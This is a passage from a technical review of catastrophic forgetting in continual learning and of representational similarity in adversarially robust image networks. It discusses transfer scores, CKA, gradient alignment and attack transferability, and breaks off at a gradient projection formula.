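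One experiment tested whether low overlap protects old tasks. It added a third answer, "other", to a two-class first task, using images from all the CIFAR-10 classes that appeared in neither task. This encourages the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from the two classes it is learning. Networks trained this way could forget less when they moved to a dissimilar second task. The result supports the idea that low overlap is protective, although the extra category also gives the network more images and another answer to learn.

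The blending experiment described earlier, in which forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity, used networks with this extra category. But blending changes the images and the required answers together, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the peak comes from overlap in the features or from conflict between the rules.

A single-head test on CIFAR-100 was consistent with the four-class result. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network to sort images into six broad categories: electrical devices, food containers, vehicles, large carnivores, medium mammals and small mammals. They then replaced the animals in the medium and small mammal categories, for example foxes with raccoons and mice with squirrels. Of the other four categories, large carnivores lost the most accuracy.

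If forgetting does peak at intermediate overlap, it is hard to forecast from overlap alone, because very low and very high overlap both predict little forgetting. A forecaster also needs to know how well the network already performs the new task.

### A transfer score that uses the new task's labels

Dipu and colleagues built their forecast on that second quantity. For the 20 pairs of CIFAR-10 tasks described earlier, they used a ResNet-18 with a separate head for each task. After the network learned task A, they froze it and fitted a constrained linear probe to task B. They then repeated the fit with B's labels shuffled, which shows how large the error is when there is nothing to learn. The transfer score is

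$$\rho_{A\to B}=1-\sqrt{\frac{e_B}{e_{B,\text{shuffled}}}}$$

where each e is a probe error. If the probe's error is 64% of the shuffled-label error, the score is 0.2. Half of the 20 pairs scored below 0.067, which means that the probe's error was at least 87% of the shuffled-label error. The frozen network offered these tasks very little support, at least to a constrained probe.

Li and Hiratani (2025) designed the construction in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* to choose the order of tasks. They included the square root because, in their linear model, error scales with the square of the correlation between tasks. Their version has no probe. It tests the network trained on A directly on B and the network trained on B directly on A, then averages the two results. The score is therefore the same in both directions, and computing it requires training on both tasks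 first. Dipu and colleagues kept only the direction from A to B, so they could compute the score before any training on B.

The score is closer to the network's error on task B before training on it than to task overlap, the other factor in the theoretical formulas. The probe removes the part of that error that a good head could fix and leaves the part that requires changing the shared layers. The score does not measure task overlap, because two tasks can use the same directions in the representation even when task B's labels depend on distinctions that those directions don't capture.

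Dipu and colleagues prove that a poorly supported task does require such a change. Let H be the amount by which the best constrained readout for task B exceeds a target loss on the current representation. Let R be the largest size allowed for the readout's weights and κ the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the outputs. Any representation that reaches the target must then differ from the current one by at least

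$$D\ge\frac{H}{\kappa R}$$

D is the root-mean-square movement of the representations of task-B inputs. Forgetting depends on how the representations of task-A inputs move, so predicting forgetting from D requires a further assumption about how sensitive task A is to the changes that task B requires. Dipu and colleagues did not measure that sensitivity.

The score nevertheless correlated fairly strongly with later forgetting (−0.789), accounting for about 62% of the variation across the 20 pairs. Each of three repeats gave a correlation of −0.67 or stronger. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.66 as the number of probe images varied from 32 to 1,000 and the number of shuffles from 1 to 100. The three pairs with forgetting below 0.20 also had the three highest scores. Using the score cut the forecast error on held-out pairs by 24%, and the error was similar when all four pairs with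 the same second task were held out together (7.44 percentage points, compared with 7.62).

They also varied the tasks directly. When they shuffled different shares of the pixels in handwritten digits, the correlation between the score and forgetting was −0.804 across 96 transitions. When they rotated CIFAR-10 images by different angles, it was −0.718 across 48. Forgetting didn't peak at intermediate scores in either experiment. On the digits, it fell as the score rose and levelled off at a score of about 0.81. This doesn't contradict Ramasesh and colleagues, because the score measures how well the network already supports the new task, and forgetting can peak at intermediate task overlap without peaking at intermediate scores.

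### Similarity measures on the same pairs

Dipu and colleagues compared the score with four other measures on the same 20 pairs, all taken before training on task B.

| Measure | Strength of correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Transfer score | 0.720 |
| One-step gradient alignment | 0.447 |
| Activation covariance | 0.143 |
| Raw Jacobian overlap | 0.109 |
| Representation similarity | 0.005 |

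Jacobian overlap compares the tasks using the network's derivatives instead of its activations. With 20 independent pairs, a correlation weaker than about 0.44 would not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The correlation for gradient alignment is at about that threshold, and the three measures below it show no sign of a relationship with forgetting. In a separate check, linear CKA had a correlation of +0.113 with forgetting.

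The CKA result is hard to interpret because Dipu and colleagues don't say which layer, images or networks they compared. Before training on task B, there is only one trained network for each pair of tasks, and its task-A and task-B images have no natural pairing. If they paired the images arbitrarily, one would expect a correlation near zero whatever the relation between overlap and forgetting. If they gave the same images to networks trained on different tasks, they measured similarity between networks. They describe the measure that reached 0.005 only as "centered representation similarity", which leaves the same question open.

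A linear correlation would also understate a relation in which forgetting peaks at intermediate overlap. If forgetting followed c²(1 − c)² exactly and the overlaps were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation would be zero even though overlap completely determined forgetting. Dipu and colleagues report curved fits only for their own score. Their comparison therefore shows only that these similarity measures failed as linear predictors on these 20 pairs, not that overlap has no effect.

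Shan and colleagues found that plain feature overlap did not affect forgetting right after the second task, which is a good reason to expect measures without labels to predict forgetting poorly. Versions of Dipu and colleagues' score that used no labels had almost no correlation with forgetting (+0.03). With ten labels per class, the correlation returned to −0.55.

Labels can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe also depends on labels, and its correlation was only −0.464. Dipu and colleagues attribute their score's advantage to its direction and to the comparison with shuffled labels. But a plain probe of task B on the frozen network is also directional, and guessing gives 50% on all five tasks because each has two classes. Adding the reverse direction to the score also made little difference, changing the correlation from −0.753 to −0.771. It is unclear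 why the normalized score did so much better than plain accuracy.

### Twenty pairs from five tasks

The 20 pairs are not independent, because each task appears in eight of them, four times as the first task and four times as the second. Suppose that learning ships and trucks is unusually disruptive for reasons unrelated to the score. The four pairs in which that task comes second would then all show more forgetting, and if they also happened to have low scores, the correlation would be stronger even though the score did not explain the extra forgetting.

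In a single run, the correlation was −0.710, and an ordinary significance test gave p = 0.0005. That test assumes the task pairs are independent, which they are not, so Dipu and colleagues also used a permutation test that accounts for the dependence. It keeps the table of forgetting fixed, reassigns the five task names in the table of scores in all 120 possible ways, and recomputes the correlation each time. The correlation was at least as strong as the real one in 8 of the 120 arrangements, which gives p = 0.067, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A repeat of the experiment gave p = 0.033.

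With only five tasks, this test has little power, since even a perfect result could not give a p-value below 1/120. In a second check, which compared pairs with the same second task, forgetting fell as the score rose in four cases out of five, so differences between second tasks don't account for the whole pattern. Testing the score on 20 new tasks would be much more informative than further repeats on these five.

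Another experiment suggests that the transfer score is less useful for predicting forgetting than knowing whether both tasks come from the same group. Dipu and colleagues made two-class tasks from animals only or vehicles only, much as Ramasesh and colleagues had done. Average forgetting was 0.166 when the second task came from the same group as the first, compared with 0.306 when it came from the other group. This repeats the result that, after a two-class first task, similar second tasks cause less forgetting. But the transfer score had a correlation of only −0.19 with forgetting on these 60 transitions.

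### Range restriction and the weak results

The score also did poorly on CIFAR-100. Dipu and colleagues divided its 100 classes into ten tasks of ten classes, in three different ways, and tested all 90 ordered pairs in each division. They attribute the weak correlations to range restriction, a standard effect in statistics. Height predicts weight well in a crowd of children and adults but poorly among adults who are all nearly the same height, because other influences on weight vary as much as before. If the slope of the relation and the noise around it stay the same while the predictor's spread shrinks by a factor s, a correlation of size r becomes

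$$r'=\frac{r\,s}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2s^2}}$$

The scores had a spread of 0.090 on the five CIFAR-10 tasks and at most 0.023 on CIFAR-100. A spread of 0.022 is about 24% of the CIFAR-10 spread, and narrowing the scores that much would lower a correlation of 0.789 to 0.30.

| Tasks | Spread of the score | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five tasks | 0.090 | (reference) | −0.789 |
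| CIFAR-100, first division | 0.023 | −0.32 | −0.381 |
| CIFAR-100, second division | 0.022 | −0.30 | −0.182 |
| CIFAR-100, third division | 0.009 | −0.13 | +0.045 |

This is only a loose fit, although Dipu and colleagues regard it as a successful prediction. The first two divisions have almost the same spread, but one's correlation is twice the other's, and the third division's correlation has the wrong sign. Range restriction probably explains much of the drop, but these figures don't rule out other reasons the score might work less well on ten-class tasks, such as a shallower slope.

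They give the same explanation for a failure under one training method. Four of five optimizer settings gave correlations between −0.65 and −0.75, but plain gradient descent with batches of 128 images gave −0.111. Forgetting also varied least between pairs in that setting. However, the formula applies to a smaller spread in the score, not in forgetting. A smaller spread in forgetting weakens the correlation only if the variation that the score explains shrinks more than the rest.

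In class-incremental learning the correlation was −0.201 (p = 0.396), too weak to distinguish from zero. Range restriction may contribute here too. A single-head network can also forget through changes to the shared head, which a probe of the layers below does not measure. For a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, the correlation was −0.426, with a wide margin of error.

The forecast is worst for tasks with similar scores, which someone choosing between several plausible next tasks will often be comparing. The score also did not predict how much replay a pair needed to keep at least 90% of its task-A accuracy (the correlation was 0.01). No pair needed more than 325 stored examples.

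### A representation score on widely varying tasks

Representational measures did better in a test with a much wider range of tasks. Dipu and colleagues used four pairs of handwritten digits, such as 3 and 5. They made the second task by leaving the images unchanged, rotating them by up to 90 degrees, or shuffling between 30% and 100% of their pixels. With three random seeds, this gave 84 transitions. They counted a transition as a success if both tasks reached a set share of their reference accuracy.

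They then used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each score separated successes from failures. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Share of accuracy required | Transfer score | Representation score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.936 | 0.866 |
| 90% | 0.927 | 0.887 |
| 95% | 0.966 | 0.936 |
| 99% | 0.969 | 0.940 |

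The transfer score was ahead every time, but the gap was clearly larger than chance only at the 80% requirement. Twelve of the transitions left the images unchanged, so the second task was the same as the first. Without them, the figures for the 90% requirement were 0.903 and 0.850.

Dipu and colleagues call the second measure "representation compatibility" but never define it. It could be CKA, a subspace overlap or something that uses labels, so the result isn't evidence for any particular measure of similarity. It still suggests that some representation-based score can distinguish a slightly rotated digit task from a thoroughly scrambled one. Representation similarity gave no useful information on the 20 natural pairs, where the differences were subtler. Even if the two measures are the same, range restriction could explain part of the difference between these results.

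### Gradient alignment as a rival

If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two tasks' losses with respect to the weights, one small training step of size η on task B changes the loss on task A by approximately

$$\Delta L_A\approx-\eta\;g_A\cdot g_B$$

Training on task B helps task A when their gradients point the same way and harms it when they point in opposite directions. Unlike activation overlap, comparing gradients takes into account both the labels and the effect of a training step. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.447 in the comparison by Dipu and colleagues, which is surprisingly low for what seems the obvious predictor. This is likely in part because task A's gradient is close to zero at the end of training on A, so its direction is mostly noise, and because a single step is a poor guide to the thousands that follow.

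*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) measured gradient alignment at several points during training on task A, in circuits whose adjustable resistances serve as weights. Both tasks used the same inputs, while task B's targets ranged from identical to task A's to fully reversed. As the targets moved towards reversal, the gradients became more opposed and forgetting increased. A task halfway between the two extremes caused much less forgetting than full reversal. The two-example formula with complete overlap gives the same order, with forgetting of 0 for the same target, 1 for a target of zero and 4 for the opposite target. Alignment varied more for the intermediate tasks, where the gradients were smaller. The paper presents alignment as a local sign of conflict, not a full theory of forgetting.

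The strongest correlations come from networks trained with replay. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, compared gradients from old and new tasks using a weighted cosine,

$$\cos_H(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A^\top H\,g_B}{\sqrt{g_A^\top H\,g_A}\,\sqrt{g_B^\top H\,g_B}}$$

where the matrix H gives less weight to directions in which the gradient varies a lot from one batch to the next. They trained networks on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 and 20 from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and recorded how much accuracy each old task lost at every change of task.

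They handled the dependence between task pairs more carefully than most studies do. Anything that changes steadily along a sequence will appear to predict forgetting, so they removed the effects of the new task's position and the old task's age. They also calculated the correlation within each training run and estimated the margin of error from differences between six runs, instead of treating thousands of related pairs as independent.

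| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | −0.95 | −0.80 |
| DER++, which also stores the network's earlier outputs | −0.79 | −0.65 |
| iCaRL, which classifies by the nearest class average | +0.08 | +0.13 |

For the two methods that mix old and new gradients directly, better alignment was associated with clearly less forgetting. This relation disappeared for iCaRL, which trains the network to imitate its earlier outputs and assigns each image to the class whose stored examples have the nearest average representation. In the same runs, a measure based on representations predicted forgetting much less well, with correlations from −0.37 to +0.07. At each layer, it multiplied the mismatch between stored examples and the full old-task data by how strongly later layers amplify that mismatch.

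Gong and colleagues computed the alignment after each change of task, so these figures are not forecasts. By then the network had already forgotten what it would forget at that step, and forgetting itself changes the old task's gradient. That may be why the correlations are so much stronger than the 0.447 that Dipu and colleagues obtained by measuring beforehand. A fair comparison would measure both the transfer score and alignment before training on task B, in networks with and without replay.

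### Other settings and the best case for similarity

In a master's thesis on reinforcement learning, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) trained agents to cross a network of paths in as few steps as possible, then retrained them on a slightly altered network. Over 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity, Graham found no statistically significant effect of task similarity alone on forgetting. In the two simpler settings, average forgetting was high for the most similar tasks, fell by about half as similarity decreased, and then rose again, which is the opposite of a peak at intermediate similarity.

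That curve is weak evidence, because few tasks fell at the extremes of similarity. Forgetting was also measured as the absolute change in the number of steps, so improvements counted as forgetting. The agents chose their moves partly at random during testing, so an unchanged agent could take a different number of steps in two tests, and the difference would count as forgetting. The agents stored their knowledge in a table and had no hidden layers, and Graham measured similarity from the shapes of the path networks. The thesis therefore provides evidence about task similarity but not about representations.

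Some results do favour similarity. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, sharing classes between tasks helped even when four other tasks came between them, but this too is similarity between tasks rather than representations.

The best case for measuring similarity inside the network comes from relevant-feature similarity and rule similarity, described in the previous section. Shan (2025), in *Metrics of Task Relations Predict Continual Learning Performance*, calls them "highly predictive of forgetting severity" and reports that the predictions held on sequences of benchmark tasks as well as artificial ones. Computing either one requires labelled examples from both tasks, whereas the transfer score requires only the trained network and examples from task B.

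Dipu and colleagues did not include these two quantities in their comparison, so the similarity measures with the strongest theoretical support have not been compared with the transfer score on the same 20 pairs. Such a test would show whether knowing which directions the tasks share helps predict forgetting beyond knowing how well the network already supports the new task. It would be most informative in single-head networks, where the transfer score is a weak predictor and the theory behind the two quantities applies.

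## Whether adversarially robust networks are more alike inside

Much of the research on similarity between separately trained networks concerns adversarial robustness rather than forgetting. Its main question is whether networks that resist adversarial attacks learn the same representations.

### Adversarial training and the attack budget

Adversarial training minimizes the average loss on images that an attacker has already altered:

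$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to image x, y is the correct label, and ε is the limit on the size of δ, or attack budget. Finding the worst possible δ is too hard, so the attacker takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss, cutting δ back whenever it exceeds the limit. Some studies use an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by about 3% of its range. Others use an L2 budget, which limits the length of the whole change, so the same ε allows different changes under the two budgets.

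Adversarially robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 both normally and adversarially, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The ordinary network correctly classified 94.9% of unaltered test images and none of the attacked ones, while the robust network classified 87.6% and 44.2% correctly. The robust network's accuracy on attacked training images was 98.2%, so over half of its robustness was lost on new images.

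Cianfarani and colleagues also compared each layer's response to an image with its response to the attacked version. In the ordinary network, CKA was high in the early layers but fell to nearly zero by the last one. In the robust network, it stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. Distant layers also resembled one another far more in the robust network than in the ordinary one, and the resemblance increased with larger budgets. The researchers interpret this as a lack of specialization.

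### The convergence claim and inverted images

In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones and colleagues claimed that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. If so, a researcher who works out how one robust network operates learns something about all the others.

Testing whether robust networks are more alike inside requires dealing with a weakness in similarity scores computed on photographs. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates it with two imaginary units in different networks, one that detects cats' ears and one that detects cats' tails. Photographs that show one usually show the other, so the two units are usually active together. Linear CKA between two single units is their squared correlation, so it would be 1 if ears and tails always appeared together, even though the networks rely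 on different features.

Image inversion separates such features. One takes a target image, say a cat, and a seed image from another class, say a toucan. Gradient descent then changes the seed's pixels to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert f(s)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

where f(x) is the network's representation of the target and f(s) is its representation of the seed as it changes. The process adds only features that affect this network's representation. Inverting through the tail network gives a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear unit in the other network stays inactive.

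Suppose there are ten equally common classes and each seed is drawn at random from the nine classes other than the target's. Among images inverted through the tail network, tails appear only when the target was a cat, and ears only when the seed was a cat. Tails and ears therefore never appear together, their correlation is −1/9, and CKA falls from 1 to about 0.01.

Across nine architectures trained on ImageNet, average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted ones. Similarity on the inverted images rose as the networks became more robust. From this, Jones proposes a modified universality hypothesis, which says that different architectures learn similar features under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness.

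Some of the rise in similarity on inverted images nearly follows from what robustness means, so ordinary images give a more independent test of convergence. In examples from a later study by Klabunde and colleagues, images inverted through ordinary networks look almost exactly like the seed image. Tiny changes are enough to give a picture of a toucan the representation of a cat, much as in an adversarial attack, and a second network may not respond to those changes at all. Tiny changes have little effect on a robust network's representations, so inversion has to add visible parts of a cat, which other networks are likely to recognize. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) similarly found that images with similar representations have similar content in robust networks, but not necessarily in standard ones.

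### Four scores and three datasets

Klabunde and colleagues' 2025 re-examination included that test. They used networks trained with L2 budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3 on ImageNet1k and on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset. On CIFAR-10 they stopped at 1 because the images are smaller. They compared two architectures at a time, both trained with the same budget on the same data, at the layer just before the classifier.

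They used linear CKA, Procrustes, a form of nearest-neighbour overlap, and representation topology divergence, which compares the topology of the two clouds of points.

| Training data | Similarity on ordinary images as ε rises | Similarity on inverted images as ε rises |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet1k | Rises | Rises |
| ImageNet100 | Clear trend only in nearest-neighbour overlap | Rises |
| CIFAR-10 | Clear trend only in nearest-neighbour overlap | Rises |

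The results depended less on the choice of similarity score than on the choice of dataset, so the original finding was not just an artifact of CKA. But a universal tendency should appear on more than one image dataset.

The two failures are not equally informative. The ImageNet100 comparison used four architectures, which gives only six pairs at each budget, and similarity was high, which left less room for it to rise. The CIFAR-10 comparison used seven architectures, but adversarial training affected their accuracy very differently. Accuracies ranged from 81% to 94% without it and from 57% to 86% at a budget of 1. A network that gets 57% of images right probably represents them differently from one that gets 86% right, which could hide a tendency to converge.

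### Similar representations, different answers

Even on ImageNet1k, where the representations did become more alike, two networks chose the same class for ordinary images less often as their robustness increased.

Lower accuracy accounts for some of this, because two networks that are both wrong can be wrong in different ways. Without adversarial training, the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had accuracies of 75.8% and 73.7%, so they could agree on between 49% and 98% of images. At a budget of 3, their accuracies were 62.8% and 56.8%, and the possible range was 20% to 94%. Klabunde and colleagues note that agreement rose relative to the possible range, although they consider the bottom of the range unrealistic. Observed agreement was also well below the maximum, so the networks could have agreed more often despite their different accuracies.

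They then checked whether the representations differed mainly on the images the networks disagreed about. For the most robust ImageNet1k networks, three of the four similarity scores were slightly higher on those images. The fourth, nearest-neighbour overlap, was lower by less than one neighbour out of ten.

The remaining possibility was the classifier. Replacing it with a linear probe in each robust network raised agreement above that of both the original robust networks and the standard networks, except in pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. Agreement rose even though the new classifiers were less accurate than the old ones, which usually reduces agreement. The new classifiers also lost some robustness.

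Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge because their input representations settled late in training. This is plausible, but they report results with retrained classifiers only for the robust networks. Retraining the classifiers of standard networks might also raise agreement, in which case robustness would explain less of the effect.

### Which changes two networks both ignore

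Another way to compare two networks is to find changes in the input that barely affect one network's representation and check whether they barely affect the other's. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a given photograph. They repeat this for many photographs, then compute linear CKA between the second network's representations of the originals and of their matches. A high score means that the second network also represents each photograph and its match in nearly the same way.

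They argue that ordinary similarity scores can't measure this, because such scores only describe responses to a fixed set of images, and finding out what a network ignores requires changing its input. Their measure also depends on the order in which two networks are compared. A network that gave the same response to every input would ignore every change that another network ignores, but the reverse would not hold.

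They tested pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, with an L2 budget of 1 for the robust ones.

| Network used to make the matches | Network tested on them | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance | Same answer on the matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.97 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 35% to 52% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.94 | 89% to 90% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 56% |
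| Standard | Robust | 0.54 | 0.41 | 14% |

The two robust networks score far higher on shared invariance than the two standard ones, so adversarial training made networks more alike in what they ignore. It did not make their responses to ordinary photographs more alike here, as the robust pair's ordinary CKA is slightly lower than the standard pair's.

Even for the robust pair, this sharing is typical but not guaranteed. When Nanda and colleagues searched for matched inputs with differences that the second network responded to but the first did not, every score was below 0.1.

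The training method also matters. Standard adversarial training and two variants with different loss functions, TRADES and MART, produced networks with similar accuracy on both clean and attacked images, but shared invariance between methods was mostly around 0.5. If robustness alone determined the representation, the choice of method should matter less. Some of the apparent convergence may come from training all the networks in the same way.

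### Joining robust and ordinary networks

Cianfarani and colleagues also found very low CKA between robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture trained on the same data. Whether this makes the networks incompatible depends on their intended use. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested compatibility by model stitching. They took the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network and the later layers of another, froze both, and trained a linear connection between them.

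When they trained the connection for accuracy on ordinary images, the combined network was about as accurate as its two sources at every connection depth, even if only one of them was robust. To test robustness, they trained the connection on adversarial images instead. Joining two robust networks then preserved their robustness, but joining a robust network to an ordinary one generally did not. The main exception was joining the front of a robust network to the last few layers of an ordinary one, where the representations of each class had probably already separated into clusters.

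They also joined a robust network to itself with a linear layer. Training that layer only for ordinary accuracy made the network more accurate but much less robust, even though its original weights did not change. A single linear layer can therefore change how robust a network is, as the retrained ImageNet1k classifiers also suggest. So a high similarity score does not prove that two networks are equally robust.

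### Robust networks and the visual cortex

If robust networks converge because there is one good way to represent the visual world, one might expect them to resemble animal vision too. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested this by comparing networks with recordings from V4 and IT, two high-level visual areas, in two macaque monkeys. They used the same 3,200 images for the monkeys and the networks, drawn from eight categories such as cars, faces and fruits.

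Decision variable correlation measures whether the same images are easy or hard for two observers to classify. For each pair of categories, the method finds the direction in each observer's representation that best separates the two, and records how far along it each image falls. A car image, for example, may fall deep among the cars or close to the planes. The score is the correlation between the two observers' image positions within each category, averaged over all pairs and corrected for noise. Unlike CKA, it depends only on the directions that best separate the categories.

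| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The robust networks were more similar to one another than the two monkeys' visual cortices were, even though the networks had different architectures. They were much less similar to ordinary networks, and no more similar to the monkeys' visual cortex than ordinary networks were, so they are not converging on the representation found there. The figures for the brain are rough because they come from only 100 neurons in each of two monkeys. Qian and colleagues also attribute the high similarity to networks with similar adversarial training procedures, so the choice of procedure could account for some of the 0.69 similarity among robust networks.

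### What attack transfer says about similarity

An adversarial image made to fool one network often fools another. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a similarity score. An attack pushes an image just across one network's boundary between two classes. If the other network's boundary is in nearly the same place, the image crosses that one too. To compute the score, the researchers take images that both networks classify correctly, measure the percentage of attacks on each network that also fool the other, average the two percentages, and take the logarithm.

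The 69 ImageNet classifiers scored all had accuracies between 79% and 83%, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of the result. The average score between architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to attacks succeeding about 15% of the time. The corresponding success rate was about 26% for ResNet-50s trained by different methods and about 69% for ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights. By this measure, architecture separates ordinary networks more than training method does, and far more than random starting weights do.

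The score works less well for robust networks because it relies on every attack fooling the network it was made for, and many attacks on robust networks fail. Pairs of robust networks can therefore get low scores even when their boundaries are alike.

Cianfarani and colleagues measured how well adversarial images transfer between robust and ordinary networks of different widths on CIFAR-10. The widest networks had the following accuracy on images made to fool networks half as wide.

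| Attack made on | Accuracy of the ordinary target | Accuracy of the robust target |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| An ordinary network | 2% | 88% |
| A robust network | 78% | 67% |

They call transfer from robust to ordinary networks extremely poor and attribute this to low CKA between the two kinds of network from the first layers onward. But the two targets started from different accuracies. Attacks made on the robust network lowered the ordinary target's accuracy by about 17 points and the robust target's by about 21, which is not a large difference. The difference was far larger for attacks made on the ordinary network, which lowered the ordinary target's accuracy by 93 points and didn't lower the robust target's at all. Dissimilar representations can't fully explain this, since transfer depends on the direction and CKA is symmetric. The robust target's ability to withstand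 attacks of this size must also matter.

Similarity scores have not reliably predicted transfer either. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 ordinary image networks and found no strong or consistent correlation between CKA and the success of transferred attacks. SqueezeNet was most similar to MNASNet, for example, but attacks between them had one of SqueezeNet's lowest success rates.

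Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, had more success with a decision tree, a model that predicts using yes-or-no splits. For one group of attacks, which don't use the target's internal details, 96% of the tree's predictions were within one percentage point of the actual success rate, but those rates hardly varied between networks. For the two attacks whose success varied most, the tree did worse than guessing the average. The tree also used each network's number of layers, and larger networks were easier to fool, so its good predictions may be due more to size than to similarity. Cox and Bunzel still recommend using CKA to choose which networks to use for making test attacks.

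### From robustness to similarity, not the reverse

The experiments on convergence varied the amount or type of adversarial training and then measured similarity, so they are reasonable evidence that adversarial training makes networks more alike in some respects, especially in what they ignore. They do not show that making networks more alike would make them robust.

Networks can be alike inside without being robust. Two standard ResNet-18s had a CKA of 0.97, yet standard networks of this kind classified none of the attacked images correctly. Resembling another network gives no protection if both have the same weakness. Resembling something more robust might help, and Qian and colleagues cite work in which training networks to match monkey recordings made them more robust.

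None of these researchers trained a network on a second task and then tested it on the first, so their results are not direct evidence about forgetting. Besides affecting the similarity between networks, adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes distant layers within a network more alike. If robust networks did forget less, either of those changes could be the reason, rather than the networks' similarity to one another.

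## Whether forgetting and adversarial weakness share a mechanism

Peng and colleagues argue that training on a new task is an unintended attack on the old one through changes to the weights. If they are right, forgetting and adversarial weakness may have a common cause, and a defence against one might help with the other.

### Steep directions in the old task's loss

The argument concerns the old task's loss surface, which gives the loss on task A for every setting of the weights. With two weights, it can be pictured as a landscape whose height is the loss. Training on task A ends near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is close to zero, so how much the loss rises from there depends on how sharply the surface curves upward. It is almost flat in most directions but rises steeply in a few. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this shape. Its eigenvectors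 are the directions, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them.

If training on task B moves the weights by Δθ, the loss on task A rises by approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\;\alpha\;\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2\;\bar h$$

Here h̄ is the average curvature over all directions, which measures sensitivity to random changes, and ‖Δθ‖² is the squared size of the update. The alignment α is the damage this update does divided by the average damage from random updates of the same size.

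Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in all the others, so the average is 0.1. A random step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0005 on average. A step of the same length entirely along the steep direction raises it by 0.5. If only 10% of the step's squared length lies along the steep direction, the rise is 0.05 and α is 100.

The formula is only a rewritten form of the standard second-order approximation near a minimum, so the evidence for the attack analogy is the measured size of α. Peng and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, then examined the first update for the second task. Nearly 10% of that update's squared length was along the steepest 0.06% of directions, about 170 times the share expected of a random update. Over the first 80 steps, α was on the order of 1,000. Random changes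 of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

They also followed the image task with a language task, which was to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They used two networks that process an image as a series of patches and so can also take text. The updates still aligned with the steep directions of the image task, even though the two tasks shared no data.

### How the old weights steer the new task

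Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weights that task A leaves behind. Their theory covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, W₁ to W_L, with nothing in between. The gradient of task B's loss for layer i is

$$G_i=(W_L\cdots W_{i+1})^\top\,E\,(W_{i-1}\cdots W_1)^\top$$

where E combines task B's errors with its inputs. The products on either side of E come from the layers after and before layer i. The same two products determine how much a change to layer i affects the answers on task A.

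Training on task A with weight decay leaves each weight matrix approximately low-rank, meaning that it transmits a few directions strongly and nearly blocks the rest. Multiplying the matrices together exaggerates the difference. If each of four layers passes one direction at full strength and another at half strength, the second emerges at about 6% of its original strength. The products therefore confine task B's gradient to the same small subspace that contains the directions in which task A's loss is steepest.

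For L layers of d units each, the theory gives a lower bound on alignment of roughly

$$\alpha\gtrsim\frac{L\,d}{2r}$$

where r is the effective number of strong directions, calculated from the correlation between task A's inputs and targets. A network with one layer has no other layers to confine the gradient, so r equals d and the bound is only 0.5. With two layers of 784 units and ten equally strong directions, the bound is already 78, and with four layers it is 157. Experiments on handwritten digits showed the predicted jump between one layer and two, although studies disagree about whether greater depth causes more forgetting in practice.

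The proof covers only the first step of training on task B and assumes that task B is a random rotation of task A. Peng and colleagues also measured alignment in ordinary nonlinear networks, but they did not determine how it arises there.

### Gradient projection and its missing half

Gradient projection methods reduce forgetting by removing the most harmful part of each update. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, explain how one of them, gradient projection memory (GPM), works. After task A, GPM records the inputs that each layer receives from a sample of task-A images and finds their main directions. If the columns of P are those directions, GPM replaces each later gradient G for that layer with

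$$G\,(I-PP^\top)$$

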